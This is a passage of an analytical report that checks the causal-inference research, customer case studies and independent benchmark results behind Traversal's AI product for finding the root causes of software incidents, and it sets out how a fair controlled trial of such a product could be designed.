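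Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on an online company's trial of four discount levels, including no discount, in 25 groups of customers. They hid half of the 100 results and predicted them from the other half. The typical squared error was 2 percent or less of the error from averaging the groups that had received the discount. On data about Covid-19 deaths in 27 countries, the typical improvement over averaging was 80 percent for moderate restrictions on movement, 46 percent for light ones and 8 percent for severe ones. All three cases had passed the paper's check of whether the weights would carry over. The researchers attribute the weak result for severe restrictions to the small number of deaths in those countries, which left little variation to predict.

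Raj Agrawal worked on finding the graph itself. Suppose the database, the identity service and checkout all slow down together, and the correlation between the database and checkout disappears once an analyst accounts for identity. Trouble may have spread from the database through identity to checkout, from checkout through identity to the database, or from identity to both. All three graphs produce the same correlations. Observation alone can generally narrow the possibilities only to a family of graphs like this one, and analysts need experiments to choose among them.

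*ABCD-Strategy* (Agrawal, Squires and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for choosing experiments when each one is expensive. It picks the experiments expected to remove the most uncertainty. In one example, any variable in a chain of 15 could be the source. Disturbing the middle one shows which side the source is on, because the effects spread only downstream. At most seven candidates remain, then three, then one, so three experiments are enough if each produces plenty of data. In simulations with 11-variable chains, the method greatly reduced the uncertainty in every run, while experiments chosen at random barely reduced it in the median run. On a simulated network of ten genes, the method also beat random choice for several central genes, though the results varied widely.

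Raaz Dwivedi's work is closest to the engineer's narrow question, because it estimates what would have happened to one unit at one moment. With 100 units, 100 moments and two treatments, there are 20,000 average outcomes to estimate but only 10,000 observations, since each unit gets one treatment at a time. *Counterfactual inference in sequential experiments* (Dwivedi, Tian and colleagues, 2022) makes the problem solvable by assuming that a few hidden features determine the outcomes. If each unit and each moment has two features for each treatment, there are only 800 unknowns. The method then estimates a missing outcome from the units that have behaved most similarly. One of its tests used a trial of phone notifications that encouraged people to walk.

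The method needs data from many time periods. In one of the paper's main settings, the margin of error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of periods, so halving the margin takes 16 times as many periods. The paper also assumes that a treatment has no delayed effects and does not affect units that didn't receive it.

### How much of this carries over to incidents?

The idea that carries over best is comparing a troubled system with similar ones. If a release has reached half of a company's servers, the other half show what would have happened without it, and a weighted average of those servers may be a closer match than a plain one. Agrawal's principle is also useful. A read-only product can't run experiments, but it can choose the query that would rule out the most candidates. The same principle applies to undoing changes. If one of the retailer's 31 releases is at fault and engineers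 can undo them in groups, they can find it in five steps by halving the list each time.

Other parts apply poorly to software. Agarwal and Dwivedi's methods assume that treating one unit doesn't affect the others, but in an outage, trouble in one service spreads to others. This is a problem when the units are checkout, identity and the database, but not when they are separate data centres. Changes also arrive in sequences, and *Synthetic Blips* (2022) finds that a simple extension of synthetic interventions to sequences requires exponentially more comparison units as the sequences get longer. Ten successive yes-or-no changes have 1,024 possible histories. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that each change has an additive effect on later outcomes, but two software changes that are harmless alone can break a system together.

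No published paper appears to describe how Traversal's product finds causes. AI Engineer reports that the company's researchers developed a benchmark called ORCA-Bench, but a set of test problems doesn't explain how the product solves them. When Agrawal described the agents' statistical tools in an interview with Sequoia Capital, his example was anomaly detection, which identifies abnormal measurements and doesn't need a causal graph. The research may well have influenced the product's design, but no public evidence shows that customers use the estimators in these papers or that the papers' guarantees apply to the product's diagnoses.

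### Causal discovery on test systems

Many researchers have tried to learn a causal graph from the metrics of a failing system and then trace the fault through it. The best-known tool is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts by linking every variable to every other, then removes the link between two variables if their correlation disappears after accounting for others. Finally, it works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can.

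*Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) compared nine methods for learning graphs and 21 for finding faults. Microservices are small programs that together make up an application, as in the retailer's example. The study scored each graph from 0 to 1 on simulated data, with points lost for both missing and false arrows. The best score was 0.54 on graphs of ten variables and 0.38 on graphs of 50. Every method was worse at finding the direction of a link than at finding the link. This is a serious weakness for fault-finding, because the direction shows which end of the link is the cause and which is the symptom.

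The researchers then injected faults such as processor overload and memory leaks into three demonstration applications. They also tested a method that guesses at random, and believe they were the first to include one. Most of the methods that learn a graph and then trace the fault through it did about as well as random guessing. The results below are for processor overload in Train Ticket, a booking system with 64 services. The score is the share of cases in which a method's list of top suspects includes the faulty service, averaged over lists of one to five services.

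| Method | Uses a causal graph? | Score with the exact failure time | Score with the time set 60 seconds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 0.07 | Does not use the time |
| PC algorithm with PageRank | Yes | 0.07 | Does not use the time |
| CIRCA | Yes | 0.66 | 0 |
| NSigma | No | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| BARO | No | 0.90 | 0.81 |

NSigma and BARO only measure how far each metric has moved from its earlier values, yet they beat the causal methods, which weakens the case for products based on causal analysis. But Pham and colleagues created BARO themselves, and they ran CIRCA with a graph learned from the data, although its designers meant it to use engineers' knowledge of how the services connect. In the last column, a one-minute error makes each method treat the first minute of the failure as normal behaviour. This error alone severely reduced the accuracy of both CIRCA and NSigma.

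Causal methods did better in a newer comparison. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (Pham, 2026) covers 735 injected faults of 11 types and counts how often each method ranks the right component first. CIRCA did so 56 percent of the time and BARO only 19 percent, although BARO had the right component in its top three 74 percent of the time. In one case, BARO wrongly identified an email service as the cause because its response time had risen from 4.6 to 5.0 milliseconds. The response time had been so steady before the failure that this small change produced a very high score.

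Ranking by the size of the disturbance can also fail because a disturbance can grow as it spreads. If a service calls a slow database 16 times in a row for each request, a 50-millisecond delay in the database becomes an 800-millisecond delay in the service. Even after adjusting for each one's usual variation, the symptom can look four times as abnormal as the cause. Pham's own method, CIE, searches for components with both internal trouble, such as high memory use, and external trouble, such as slow replies. A component that is waiting for another should show only external trouble. CIE ranked the right component first in 68 percent of cases without using a graph, though Pham chose its settings on the same 735 faults.

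Four methods in the comparison used the system's real dependencies, and none scored above 10 percent. One was a language-model agent tested on only 239 of the cases. Another, Simple-Traversal, has no connection with the company. It looks for an abnormal component that doesn't depend on any other abnormal component, and it scored 9 percent. Knowing the real dependencies is evidently not enough if a method is poor at judging which components are abnormal.

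None of this research tested Traversal's product. Most of the methods used only metrics, while Traversal also reads logs, traces, code and release records. The test applications are also far smaller than a bank's systems, and the researchers knew which fault they had injected. The results do show that the label "causal" is a poor guide to a method's accuracy, because two causal methods can differ as much as a good guess and a random one.

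### What the records leave out

The worked example was easy to solve because the company had recorded the confounder, but companies don't record every confounder. Two services may slow down because they share a physical machine with a third program that nobody monitors. Some discovery methods, including the PC algorithm, assume that no such hidden cause exists. Others allow for one, but at best they can show that something unmeasured may connect the two services, without identifying the program.

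A dependency map differs from a causal graph because services can affect each other without calling each other. Two services on the same machine may have no link on the map, yet either can slow the other down by using up the machine's memory. The map can also lack real calls, such as those to an old system that produces no traces. For an engine that eliminates candidates, a missing link is worse than a spurious one because the engine can rule out the true cause before looking at any other evidence.

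Feedback is another difficulty. Suppose checkout retries a failed request up to twice, and each attempt fails 40 percent of the time. The average payment then takes 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 attempts, so the already slow database receives 56 percent more requests from checkout, which slow it further. The database is now both a cause and an effect of the timeouts. Ordinary causal graphs, including those in Agrawal's paper, do not allow loops. Analysts can remove the loop by treating the database's state at each second as a separate variable, but the measurements must be closer together than the time the loop takes, and once-a-minute metrics are again too coarse. Pham had measurements every second and found that CIE was right 81 percent of the time with only the first tenth of the data after a failure, compared with 68 percent with all of it. A likely reason is that symptoms keep growing as a failure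 spreads.

Finally, many serious failures happen only once. The 62 and 13.5 percent figures came from 2,000 intervals with the change active and 18,000 without it, but the retailer's faulty release went out once, which is too few to estimate a failure rate. The retailer would have stopped taking payments before there were enough repetitions for a good estimate. For such a failure, the evidence that the release caused it has to come from the mechanism, the timing and what happens when someone undoes the release.

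### What maps, change records and deliberate tests add

A defender of Traversal could reasonably reply that nobody investigates an incident with metrics alone. Engineers know much of the structure that discovery algorithms struggle to learn. If code and traces show that identity waits for the database and checkout waits for identity, an investigator has good reason to favour one of the three graphs above. An incomplete map can still be useful, so long as the engine treats a missing link as only weak evidence that no dependency exists.

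Records of changes are even more valuable. In the worked example, one column showing when the change was active was enough to correct the figure from 62 percent to 13.5 percent. A release also comes from outside the running system, usually for reasons unrelated to the database's speed at the time, so it resembles an experiment, though imperfectly. Teams tend to release software during working hours, when traffic may be high anyway, and sometimes they release an urgent fix because the system is already failing.

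The strongest evidence comes from deliberately changing something, and a single test can settle a question that years of watching the database and the application could not. Undoing a release is a "do" in Pearl's sense, because the engineer sets the variable instead of watching it. Suppose engineers remove the configuration change from the worked example and the application then works for five minutes in a row. The probability of that result would be about 77 percent if the change were the cause, but only 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000, if the change were irrelevant and the application were still failing 90 percent of the time.

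Even this test can mislead. A surge in traffic may have ended by itself, or another team may have fixed something in the same five minutes. Undoing a release usually restarts the program too, which clears its memory, so the restart may be what fixed the problem. The test can also make a correct diagnosis look wrong, because retries may keep a database overloaded after engineers have removed the original fault. Engineers can avoid most of these errors by undoing the change on half the servers and restarting the other half without undoing it, but they will seldom want to do this while customers can't pay.

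With read-only access, Traversal's product can suggest such a test but can't perform it, so the best evidence for its diagnosis comes after the engineer has acted on it. Until then, the diagnosis is a hypothesis that fits the map, the timing and the known mechanisms. That is much better than a bare correlation but weaker than Traversal's claim that "it tells you exactly what broke". Rivals can use the same kinds of evidence, as Atlassian's system does, and any product with access to a company's release history can look for what changed. If Traversal has an advantage, it must come from keeping a better map or weighing the evidence more accurately, and its published research can't show whether it does either.

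## What do the customer results show?

The best evidence of how well Traversal's product works is the public results from seven customers, mostly in case studies that Traversal wrote to win more business. They suggest that the product often helps engineers find the cause of an incident sooner. It is much harder to tell how often it helps or how much time it saves, because only one case study gives the number of incidents tested and the meaning of "accuracy" varies between customers.

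| Customer | Incidents tested | What counted as correct | Accuracy | Cut in time to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto exchange | 25 past incidents | Exact cause, or a much narrower search | 75% (about a third exact) | Over 40%, projected |
| Fortune 100 financial company | Number undisclosed | Root cause found | 82% | 32% |
| PepsiCo | Number undisclosed, four applications | Undefined | Over 80% | No figure |
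| DigitalOcean | Number undisclosed, three months | Relevant logs, metrics or code changes found | 73% | 38% |
| Eventbrite | Number undisclosed | Root cause found | Over 70% | No figure |
| Harvey | Number undisclosed | Root cause "helpful" | 92% | No figure |
| Cloudways | Number undisclosed | Same conclusion as an experienced engineer | Over 90% or over 95% | 70% |

### The crypto exchange's 25 incidents

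The most informative case is a large cryptocurrency exchange that Traversal does not name. It runs nearly 1,500 services and has more than 1,800 incidents a year. Two of its senior engineers spent four days on a backtest, replaying 25 past incidents and scoring the product's answers for accuracy and speed. Traversal doesn't say who chose the 25. They were about one in 70 of a year's incidents, so choosing well-documented ones could have raised the score, even if nobody meant to favor the product.

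Traversal reports "75% RCA accuracy" (root cause analysis), which counts incidents where the product either found the exact cause or substantially narrowed the search. It found the exact cause in roughly a third of incidents. Out of 25 incidents, that would be about 8 exact answers, 11 narrower searches and 6 failures. Since 75 percent of 25 isn't a whole number, Traversal either rounded down from 76 percent or left some incidents out of scope. For the retailer, "the database is slow" might count as a narrower search. Traversal's *The AI SRE Benchmark Everyone Underrates* later repeated the 75 percent figure without the definition.

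A sample of 25 is also too small to estimate the rates precisely. If the incidents were a random sample, 8 exact answers out of 25 would give a 95 percent interval of about 17 to 52 percent for the true rate, and 19 out of 25 would give about 57 to 89 percent. These intervals don't account for bias in how the incidents were chosen.

The exchange's engineers spend 95 percent of an incident locating the relevant signals and only 5 percent deploying a fix, according to Traversal. We can use this to check the projected 40 percent cut in resolution time. Suppose that all incidents last equally long and that an exact answer reduces the search to nothing. Exact answers would then save at most:

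0.32 × 0.95 = 0.304, or about 30 percent

The other 10 points would have to come from the 11 incidents with a narrower search. Searching in those incidents takes 42 percent of the total time, so the product would have to shorten it by about a quarter. That is possible, but the calculation allows no time for running the product, checking its answers or recovering from its failures. If exact answers removed only four-fifths of the search, partial answers would have to remove nearly two-fifths. The exchange's incidents actually last from 30 minutes to more than eight hours, so the saving could be larger if the exact answers were mostly for long incidents, or smaller if they were mostly for short ones. Traversal doesn't publish its own calculation.

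The saving has to be a projection because nobody was waiting for an answer during the replay. Replays can also reveal the answer to the product, because after an incident the tickets and Slack messages it reads often contain the engineers' own explanation of what went wrong. A fair replay must hide everything written after the investigation would have begun, and Traversal doesn't say whether the engineers did so.

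The exchange compared several vendors, and Traversal says it won on accuracy and speed, but it gives no scores for its rivals. Its other two advantages were that it could run inside the exchange's own cloud and needed no manual set-up. An engineer on the evaluation team mentions only those two in the case study's testimonial. The testimonial quotes the engineer as saying that Traversal handles "building the offline ref", but the same quotation on Traversal's customer page has "building the Production World Model™" instead, so at least one version isn't what the engineer said.

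A separate test covered Chat with Prod, the question-answering product. The exchange has about a dozen internal support channels, each taking up roughly one senior engineer's time, or 24,000 hours a year in all. Traversal claims in its headline that the exchange "reclaimed" 2,000 of these hours a month, which adds up to all 24,000 and would mean that senior engineers no longer had to answer any questions. The test consisted of 20 past investigations and 30 questions, and the only result Traversal has published is that the product "performed strongly". On its homepage, Traversal more accurately describes the saving as "projected".

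### Why did 82 percent accuracy save only 32 percent of the time?

Traversal (2026) reported that at a Fortune 100 financial company, the product identified root causes 82 percent of the time and cut MTTR by 32 percent. In the remaining cases, it reportedly helped narrow the search. This suggests that the 82 percent excludes cases where the product only narrowed the search. If so, the comparable figure for the crypto exchange is about a third, not 75 percent. The two companies' systems and incidents differ, but the gap between 82 percent and a third is large enough to need an explanation.

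Scope may be part of the explanation. The 82 percent figure covers only applications in a pilot, and only where Traversal had the necessary connections to monitoring tools. This is a reasonable way to test the search itself, but an engineer in an outage doesn't know beforehand whether the cause is within scope. If 60 percent of all incidents had causes within scope, for example, the product would find the cause in about 49 percent of all incidents.

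The 32 percent is also surprisingly low. If this company spent 95 percent of each incident searching, as the exchange does, instant answers in 82 percent of incidents would cut MTTR by 78 percent. Perhaps its engineers spend more of their time on repairs, take a while to check each answer, or had already found many of the causes by the time the answer arrived. Accuracy doesn't reliably predict how much time a customer will save.

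It is also unclear whether anyone measured the 32 percent. The case study doesn't state the number of incidents, who did the scoring or the comparison period, and it refers at one point to "potential investigation time reduction". It says that Traversal "will complete" its analyses in minutes. The same sentence appears in quotation marks among the testimonials on the customer page, with "completes" instead of "will complete".

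The company is probably American Express. Traversal's homepage credits American Express with a 32 percent cut, and the case study came out the day Amex Ventures announced its investment. In Traversal's press release that day, the head of infrastructure at American Express said, "We look forward to seeing how Traversal can streamline root cause analysis", which would be an odd way to describe a benefit the company had already measured. SiliconANGLE's report on the deal contains no results from American Express either.

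The product took almost six months to reach frontline use at the financial company, which ran it on its own premises, and seven days at the exchange. Traversal promises "days to weeks, not months" in its fact sheet for chatbots.

### How PepsiCo saved 6,000 hours

PepsiCo tried Traversal's product for four weeks on four of its more than 3,000 applications. The pilot covered past and live incidents. Traversal reports over 80 percent accuracy but does not define accuracy. PepsiCo then planned to extend the product to 66 applications, which is some evidence that its staff found it useful.

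Traversal also says that PepsiCo saves 6,000 engineering hours a year, or about 500 a month. It assumes that each high-priority alert takes engineers ten minutes less and that there are 100 such alerts a day. But PepsiCo had a backlog of more than 700 high-severity alerts when the pilot began, so its engineers were not keeping up. When Traversal investigates an alert that no engineer would have opened, it may prevent an outage, but it doesn't save an engineer ten minutes. Traversal also credits the same 500 hours a month to its incident investigations, although it calculated them from alerts.

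One live incident gives a better idea of what the product can do. Early on 31 October 2025, PepsiCo warehouse workers lost the application that tells them which pallets to move. Within three minutes, Traversal had found an overloaded processor on a shared server and a software release from 21 minutes earlier. PepsiCo contained the problem within half an hour. Traversal says a manual investigation alone would have taken hours, but nobody did one, so the claim can't be checked.

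Comparing MTTR before and after PepsiCo bought the product wouldn't show whether Traversal shortened outages. Elastic, one of the six sources that Traversal reads at PepsiCo, says MTTR fell 30 percent, or 4.8 hours, with its own software, which implies an earlier average of 16 hours. PepsiCo also cut its monitoring tools from 55 to fewer than 20. When a company makes several improvements at about the same time, each vendor can take credit for the same shorter outages. Companies also tend to buy reliability tools after a bad few months, and the next few months would probably have been better anyway.

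### When does the clock start?

DigitalOcean cut its MTTR by 38 percent, according to Traversal (2025). An incident in the same case study shows how much such a figure depends on the starting time:

- 4:54 p.m. Customers find that they can't choose a data centre for a new virtual machine.
- 5:52 p.m. Engineers open a Slack channel, and Traversal joins it.
- 6:03 p.m. Traversal identifies a recent code change as the cause.
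- 6:20 p.m. Engineers have undone the change and the incident is over.

Traversal says that engineers fixed the problem in 28 minutes, but customers had it for 86. Most of that time passed before anyone used Traversal. If engineers would have needed 60 minutes to find the cause, instead of Traversal's 11, the product saved 49 minutes. That would have shortened the incident by 64 percent measured from the start of the Slack channel (from 77 minutes to 28), but by 36 percent measured from when customers first had trouble (from 135 minutes to 86).

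Over three months at DigitalOcean, the product "correctly identified the relevant logs, metrics, or PRs" (pull requests, or proposed code changes) in 73 percent of in-scope incidents. This is an easier standard than finding the cause, since the relevant log in the retailer's incident could be the one that recorded a timeout. Even so, the result is lower than suggested by Bratin Saha, then DigitalOcean's technology chief, who said of the trials before deployment that "every single time, they knocked it out of the park". Either the trial incidents were easier than everyday ones or the judges were more generous.

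The case study gives the time saved as 3,600 hours a year in one place and 36,000 in another. About 50 engineers use the product each month, so 36,000 hours would be 720 hours per engineer, more than a third of a working year. The smaller figure is far more likely, and Traversal's homepage uses it. The summary of a talk by Traversal says both that DigitalOcean cut its MTTR by 38 percent and that it cut it by 40 percent, which looks like rounding. The homepage also claims that DigitalOcean had 21 percent fewer incidents, but gives no dates or method.

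Traversal (2025) reported that, at the ticketing company Eventbrite, it found the root cause more than 70 percent of the time and cut the time to find it by 90 percent. It attributes most of the misses to a lack of access or connections to data, so Eventbrite, unlike the financial company, appears to have counted such misses as failures. Traversal forecasts the saving of 2,400 hours in its headline but describes it as "already" made in the text. The $740,000 saved from less downtime is an estimate.

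Eventbrite's sample incident also involved a long delay. Its order-processing system slowed at 22:10, but the on-call engineer didn't report the problem until 01:23. Three minutes later, Traversal traced it to DynamoDB, a database service that Amazon runs. The engineer confirmed this on Amazon's public status page. Traversal estimates that it saved the engineer 45 minutes of investigation. That is plausible, but a faster diagnosis couldn't repair Amazon's database or shorten the more than three hours that passed before the engineer reported the problem.

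Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, is the only customer with a published count of misleading answers. Traversal's homepage puts each customer's figures just before its quotation, and the figures before Harvey's show that 92 percent of root causes were helpful, none were misleading, and the median time to a final answer was ten minutes. The lack of misleading answers matters because Traversal's *AI SRE* argues that a fast wrong answer is worse than no answer. But 92 percent could mean 11 of 12 incidents or 92 of 100. Seeing no misleading answers in 12 incidents would be compatible with a true rate as high as 22 percent, while with 100 incidents the limit would be about 3 percent.

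The figures beside Nubank's quotation are the size of its systems and its number of customers, not results. In the quotation, Nubank's chief executive, David Vélez, says that the bank is five weeks into its rollout and that "It's early".

### Cloudways and the simplest faults

Cloudways, a web-hosting company owned by DigitalOcean, worked with Traversal on Copilot, a tool that diagnoses problems on customers' servers. Copilot has the highest accuracy of any customer case. Ayaz Ahmed Khan, a senior engineering director at DigitalOcean, said in webhosting.today's *Copilot QA* (2026) that his team compared Copilot's answers with real support cases and asked whether an experienced engineer would reach the same conclusion. He put its accuracy at over 90 percent. A Cloudways manager gave a figure of over 95 percent in a testimonial for Traversal.

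According to DigitalOcean's *Scaling autonomous site reliability*, people review a random sample of Copilot's answers, and a second AI agent judges answers for quality and correctness. The reviewers' findings help keep the AI judge up to date. This is a sensible system, particularly because the sample is random, but DigitalOcean hasn't published the scores.

The faults Copilot diagnoses are much easier than a bank's. Khan said it does best with common problems such as floods of bot traffic, full disks and slow database queries, and less well with conflicts between website plug-ins. DigitalOcean describes an agent that sends commands to a customer's server, reads the replies and repeats until it has enough information. This resembles the ordinary agent design that Traversal's founders abandoned for large companies. A bank can therefore learn very little from Copilot's accuracy about how well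 the Causal Search Engine would trace a fault across thousands of services.

The reported time savings also vary. Khan's employer first advertised a reduction from over 45 minutes to under 10, then one from 30 to 40 minutes down to 5 or 6. Khan said the second was more representative because it came from more customers. That is a cut of about 84 percent, or more than six times faster, but he also described the improvement as "up to 4x". Traversal reports a 70 percent cut in MTTR. Some of these figures may cover only diagnosis and others the whole repair.

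Traversal says that Copilot saves 96,000 hours of support work a year and carries out more than 125,000 investigations, which would be about 46 minutes saved per investigation. But Saha put the average support request at 40 minutes, so each investigation would save more time than the request took. The figures are compatible if Copilot runs more investigations. According to the same case study, it runs over 1,000 a day, or over 365,000 a year, which would reduce the saving to about 16 minutes each. However, many investigations start from automatic alerts and don't replace a support request.

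A full-time engineer works about 2,000 hours a year, so 96,000 hours is a year's work for 48 engineers. A saving that large should be visible in the company's support budget. In webhosting.today's *Copilot QA part two* (2026), the interviewer asked Khan for specific figures for support costs or team size, and he gave diagnosis times instead. He also said that nearly 400 customers had taken part in the preview and that the company still planned to extend Copilot to everyone. Traversal says its pilot had 500 customers.

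### An average cut of 40 percent or 85 percent?

Two versions of the press release about Amex Ventures give different figures. The Business Wire version, dated 4 March 2026, says that Traversal reduces MTTR by an average of 40 percent across its enterprise clients, while the version on Traversal's site says 85 percent. A 40 percent reduction would shorten a three-hour incident to 108 minutes, and an 85 percent reduction would shorten it to 27 minutes.

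Traversal has not explained the difference. The version on its site has no date and lacks some product names found in the Business Wire version, so it could be an early draft or a later revision. Other documents don't show a steady improvement either. The fact sheet, last updated in May 2026, gives "over 85%" for MTTR and mean time to detection (MTTD) together. Traversal's *AI SRE*, from August, again gives around 40 percent for MTTR.

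The published cases fit the lower figure better. Their cuts in MTTR are 32, 38 and 70 percent, and the exchange's projected cut is 40 percent, for an average of 45 percent. For the average across all customers to be 85 percent, those with unpublished results must have done much better than any published case. Eventbrite's 90 percent cut is in the time to find a cause, which is only part of the time to resolve an incident.

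Agarwal has made larger claims in interviews. In Future Nexus' *How Traversal Prevents Million-Dollar Outages* (2026), he said that finding and fixing a fault now takes about 15 minutes instead of an average of three hours, a cut of 92 percent. The example he gave Forbes was a single unnamed bank. Dina's account does not include the length of the war-room search, so it cannot be compared with the five minutes that Traversal's agents later took.

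Measuring accuracy presents similar problems, even inside the company. In the 2025 podcast, Traversal told Sequoia Capital that its accuracy was above 90 percent, but only for incidents whose cause appears in the data. Traversal's *LLM Benchmarking for In-Context Retrieval and Reasoning in Incident Root Cause Analysis* describes an internal method for comparing a language model's diagnosis with senior engineers' eventual diagnosis. Engineers from Traversal and its customers checked a random sample of the scores before an AI judge took over. The post says that "defining 'right' in RCA isn't straightforward". It also calls two sets of diagnoses "similarly accurate" because both narrowed the problem enough to alert the correct team. Many engineers would find such a diagnosis useful during an incident, but they wouldn't call it the root cause.

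### What a controlled trial would need

Traversal advises buyers to test products on past incidents with known causes. This is a good way to rule out a bad product, but it can't show how much sooner a real outage would end. To measure that, a company has to compare incidents with and without the product over the same period.

Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes a simple comparison in which the company's engineers and its AI assistant worked on the same live incident. The assistant found the cause 3.5 times faster. Using the same incident removes any difference in difficulty. But this was only one incident, and Grafana Labs, which sells the assistant, chose to publish the result.

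In a proper trial, Traversal would investigate every incident above a certain severity, so that nobody could pick the easy ones. A computer would decide at random whether the on-call engineers saw its answer. Reviewers could score both the shown and hidden answers, so every incident would count towards accuracy. The difference in resolution times between the two groups would show how much time the product saved. For the worst outages, the company could reveal the hidden answer after half an hour. This would make the product look slightly less useful than it is, but few managers would agree to a trial without a rule like this.

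Reviewers should write down the true cause before they see any answers, and they should not know which product gave each answer. They should also separate exact answers from those that only narrow the search and those that mislead. In the retailer's incident, "the accounts team's query" would be exact, "the database" would narrow the search, and "a bug in the identity service" would be misleading. The measured time should run from the first effect on customers until service returns to normal, with a separate record of when the engineers knew the cause.

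Such a trial need not take long. Suppose that 95 percent of incidents last between one-seventh and seven times the typical duration. A company would then need about 210 incidents, half in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 32 percent cut in typical duration at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a 40 percent cut would require about 120. The crypto exchange has about 150 incidents a month, so it could finish the larger trial in six weeks. Adding a third group that uses an ordinary AI agent would help show whether Traversal's map and causal search add anything, but would require more incidents.

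Companies that don't want to hide answers during an outage could randomise the order of the rollout instead. Nubank is adding Traversal "wave by wave", and PepsiCo planned to go from four applications to 66. If either company chose the order at random, it could compare teams using Traversal with those still waiting, at almost no extra cost.

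## How well do AI agents find root causes in independent tests?

Until a company publishes a trial like that, the best independent evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of failures with known causes that anyone can use to test an agent. In 2026, the best agents named the faulty component in almost 90 percent of cases on one carefully screened benchmark. On most tests that demand a complete answer, they score between about 20 and 56 percent. Traversal does not appear to have published a score for its own product on any of these benchmarks.

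### How a benchmark marks an answer

To build a benchmark, researchers usually run a demonstration application, such as a small online shop, and send it simulated traffic. Then they break something on purpose, for example by overloading a processor or cutting a network connection. They save the telemetry from before and during the failure, and the fault they inserted becomes the correct answer.

The best-known benchmark, *OpenRCA*, uses older recordings instead. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with 1,753 failure records from a series of engineering competitions, covering a telecoms database, a bank and an online market. They cut these to 412 to balance the three systems. Three engineers then removed another 77 because data was missing or did not support the recorded cause. The remaining 335 cases come with 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces.

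One case concerns a failure in the online market between 09:00 and 09:30 on 20 March 2022. The correct answer is that a component called shippingservice-1 was reading too heavily from disk, starting at 09:09:06. If an agent answered that shippingservice-1 ran short of memory starting at 09:09:30, it would have the right component and a close enough time (OpenRCA allows a minute either way), but the wrong reason.

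| Scoring rule | Score for this answer |
|---|---|
| Component, time and reason must all be right | 0% |
| Equal credit for each of the three | 67% |
| Equal credit for component and reason only | 50% |
| Component only | 100% |

An engineer with this answer would look in the right place but might add memory, which would not help. OpenRCA's main score uses the strict rule, although each question asks for only one, two or three of the elements, chosen at random. This answer would have earned full marks on a question that asked only for the component.

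The choice of scoring rule can also change the ranking. On the leaderboard in Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in January 2025 with 11.34 percent of answers fully correct, while Gemini 1.5 Pro got 6.27 percent in its second-best run. With partial credit, that Gemini run scored 24.18 percent and Claude scored 17.31 percent.

Scoring by similarity of wording is worse. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes a real incident in which file uploads failed because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. A model's answer gave the cause as a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue, but still scored highly because it shared phrases such as "file upload" with the correct answer.

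### What current agents achieve

Scores on OpenRCA have roughly tripled since early 2025. Anthropic ran three of its models, all now old, with the agent program that Xu and colleagues had written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 12.9 percent of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 26.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 34.9 percent. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) cites a slightly better result from RCAFlow, which combines a language model with written troubleshooting workflows. RCAFlow's scores on the benchmark's three software systems add up to 130 of the 335 cases, or about 39 percent.

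*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about causes than its predecessor, OpenRCA. The researchers inserted faults into three demonstration applications and recorded how each fault spread from service to service. Some of their 500 cases have faults in two services at once. On average across 11 leading models, agents found the exact set of faulty services in 20.7 percent of cases and named at least one faulty service in 76.0 percent.

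ITBench began as a set of 102 IT tasks, and Jha's *ITBench* reported that agents resolved 11.4 percent of those in site reliability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now runs a version with IBM that has 59 diagnostic tasks in Kubernetes, software that runs services across many servers. An agent scores zero if it misses any of the true causes, according to Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026). Otherwise, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so naming the only true cause and a component that wasn't at fault earns 50 percent. The best model scored 47 percent at the launch in May 2026. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* now ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2 percent, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6 percent. The newer GPT-6 Astra took the fewest steps per task, about 13, but isn't in the top three.

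Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the highest scores in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*. They built their test, RCAtlas, from eight public datasets, screening 542 cases, rejecting 194 as faulty or unclear and choosing 90 of the rest. The coding agent Codex, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, ranked the right component first in 88.9 percent of the 90 cases, compared with 5.5 percent for a random guess. It took an average of 277 seconds a case, within the five minutes that Agarwal considers useful in an outage, and cost about 26 cents a case.

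The benchmark *CTBench* (2026) tests troubleshooting in telecoms networks. Codex with GPT-5.5 gave an exactly correct answer in 60 of 126 cases. Another benchmark, *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), gives agents replayed snapshots of Kubernetes systems.

These tests only require the agent to name a cause, while live benchmarks let it act on a running system and then check the outcome. Microsoft's AIOpsLab, one of the earliest live benchmarks, has 48 tasks. In *Building AI Agents That Actually Troubleshoot*, an engineer who writes as reliabilitywhisperer cites a 2024 success rate of about 18 percent for solving AIOpsLab's complex scenarios from start to finish. *SREGym* (2026) adds background noise and more realistic faults. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) requires the repair to survive continued traffic and a restart without damaging data. The best agent tested passed 64.3 percent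 of the time on 20 tasks.

| Benchmark | Cases | Systems | What counts as success | Recent result | Source of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 335 | Telecoms, bank, online market | Every requested element right | 35% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Anthropic |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | 500 | Three demonstration applications | Exact set of faulty services | 21% (average of 11 models) | Fang and colleagues |
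| ITBench-AA | 59 | Kubernetes applications | All causes found, with a penalty for extras | 56% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Artificial Analysis |
| RCAEval | 735 | Two shops and a booking system | Faulty component ranked first | 68% (CIE, without a language model) | Pham |
| RCAtlas | 90 | Nine systems | Faulty component ranked first | 89% (Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol) | Bi and colleagues |
| Cloud-OpsBench | 754 | Two Kubernetes systems | Root cause right | 76% | Fu and colleagues |
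| CTBench | 126 | Telecoms networks | Exact match | 48% (Codex with GPT-5.5) | *CTBench* |
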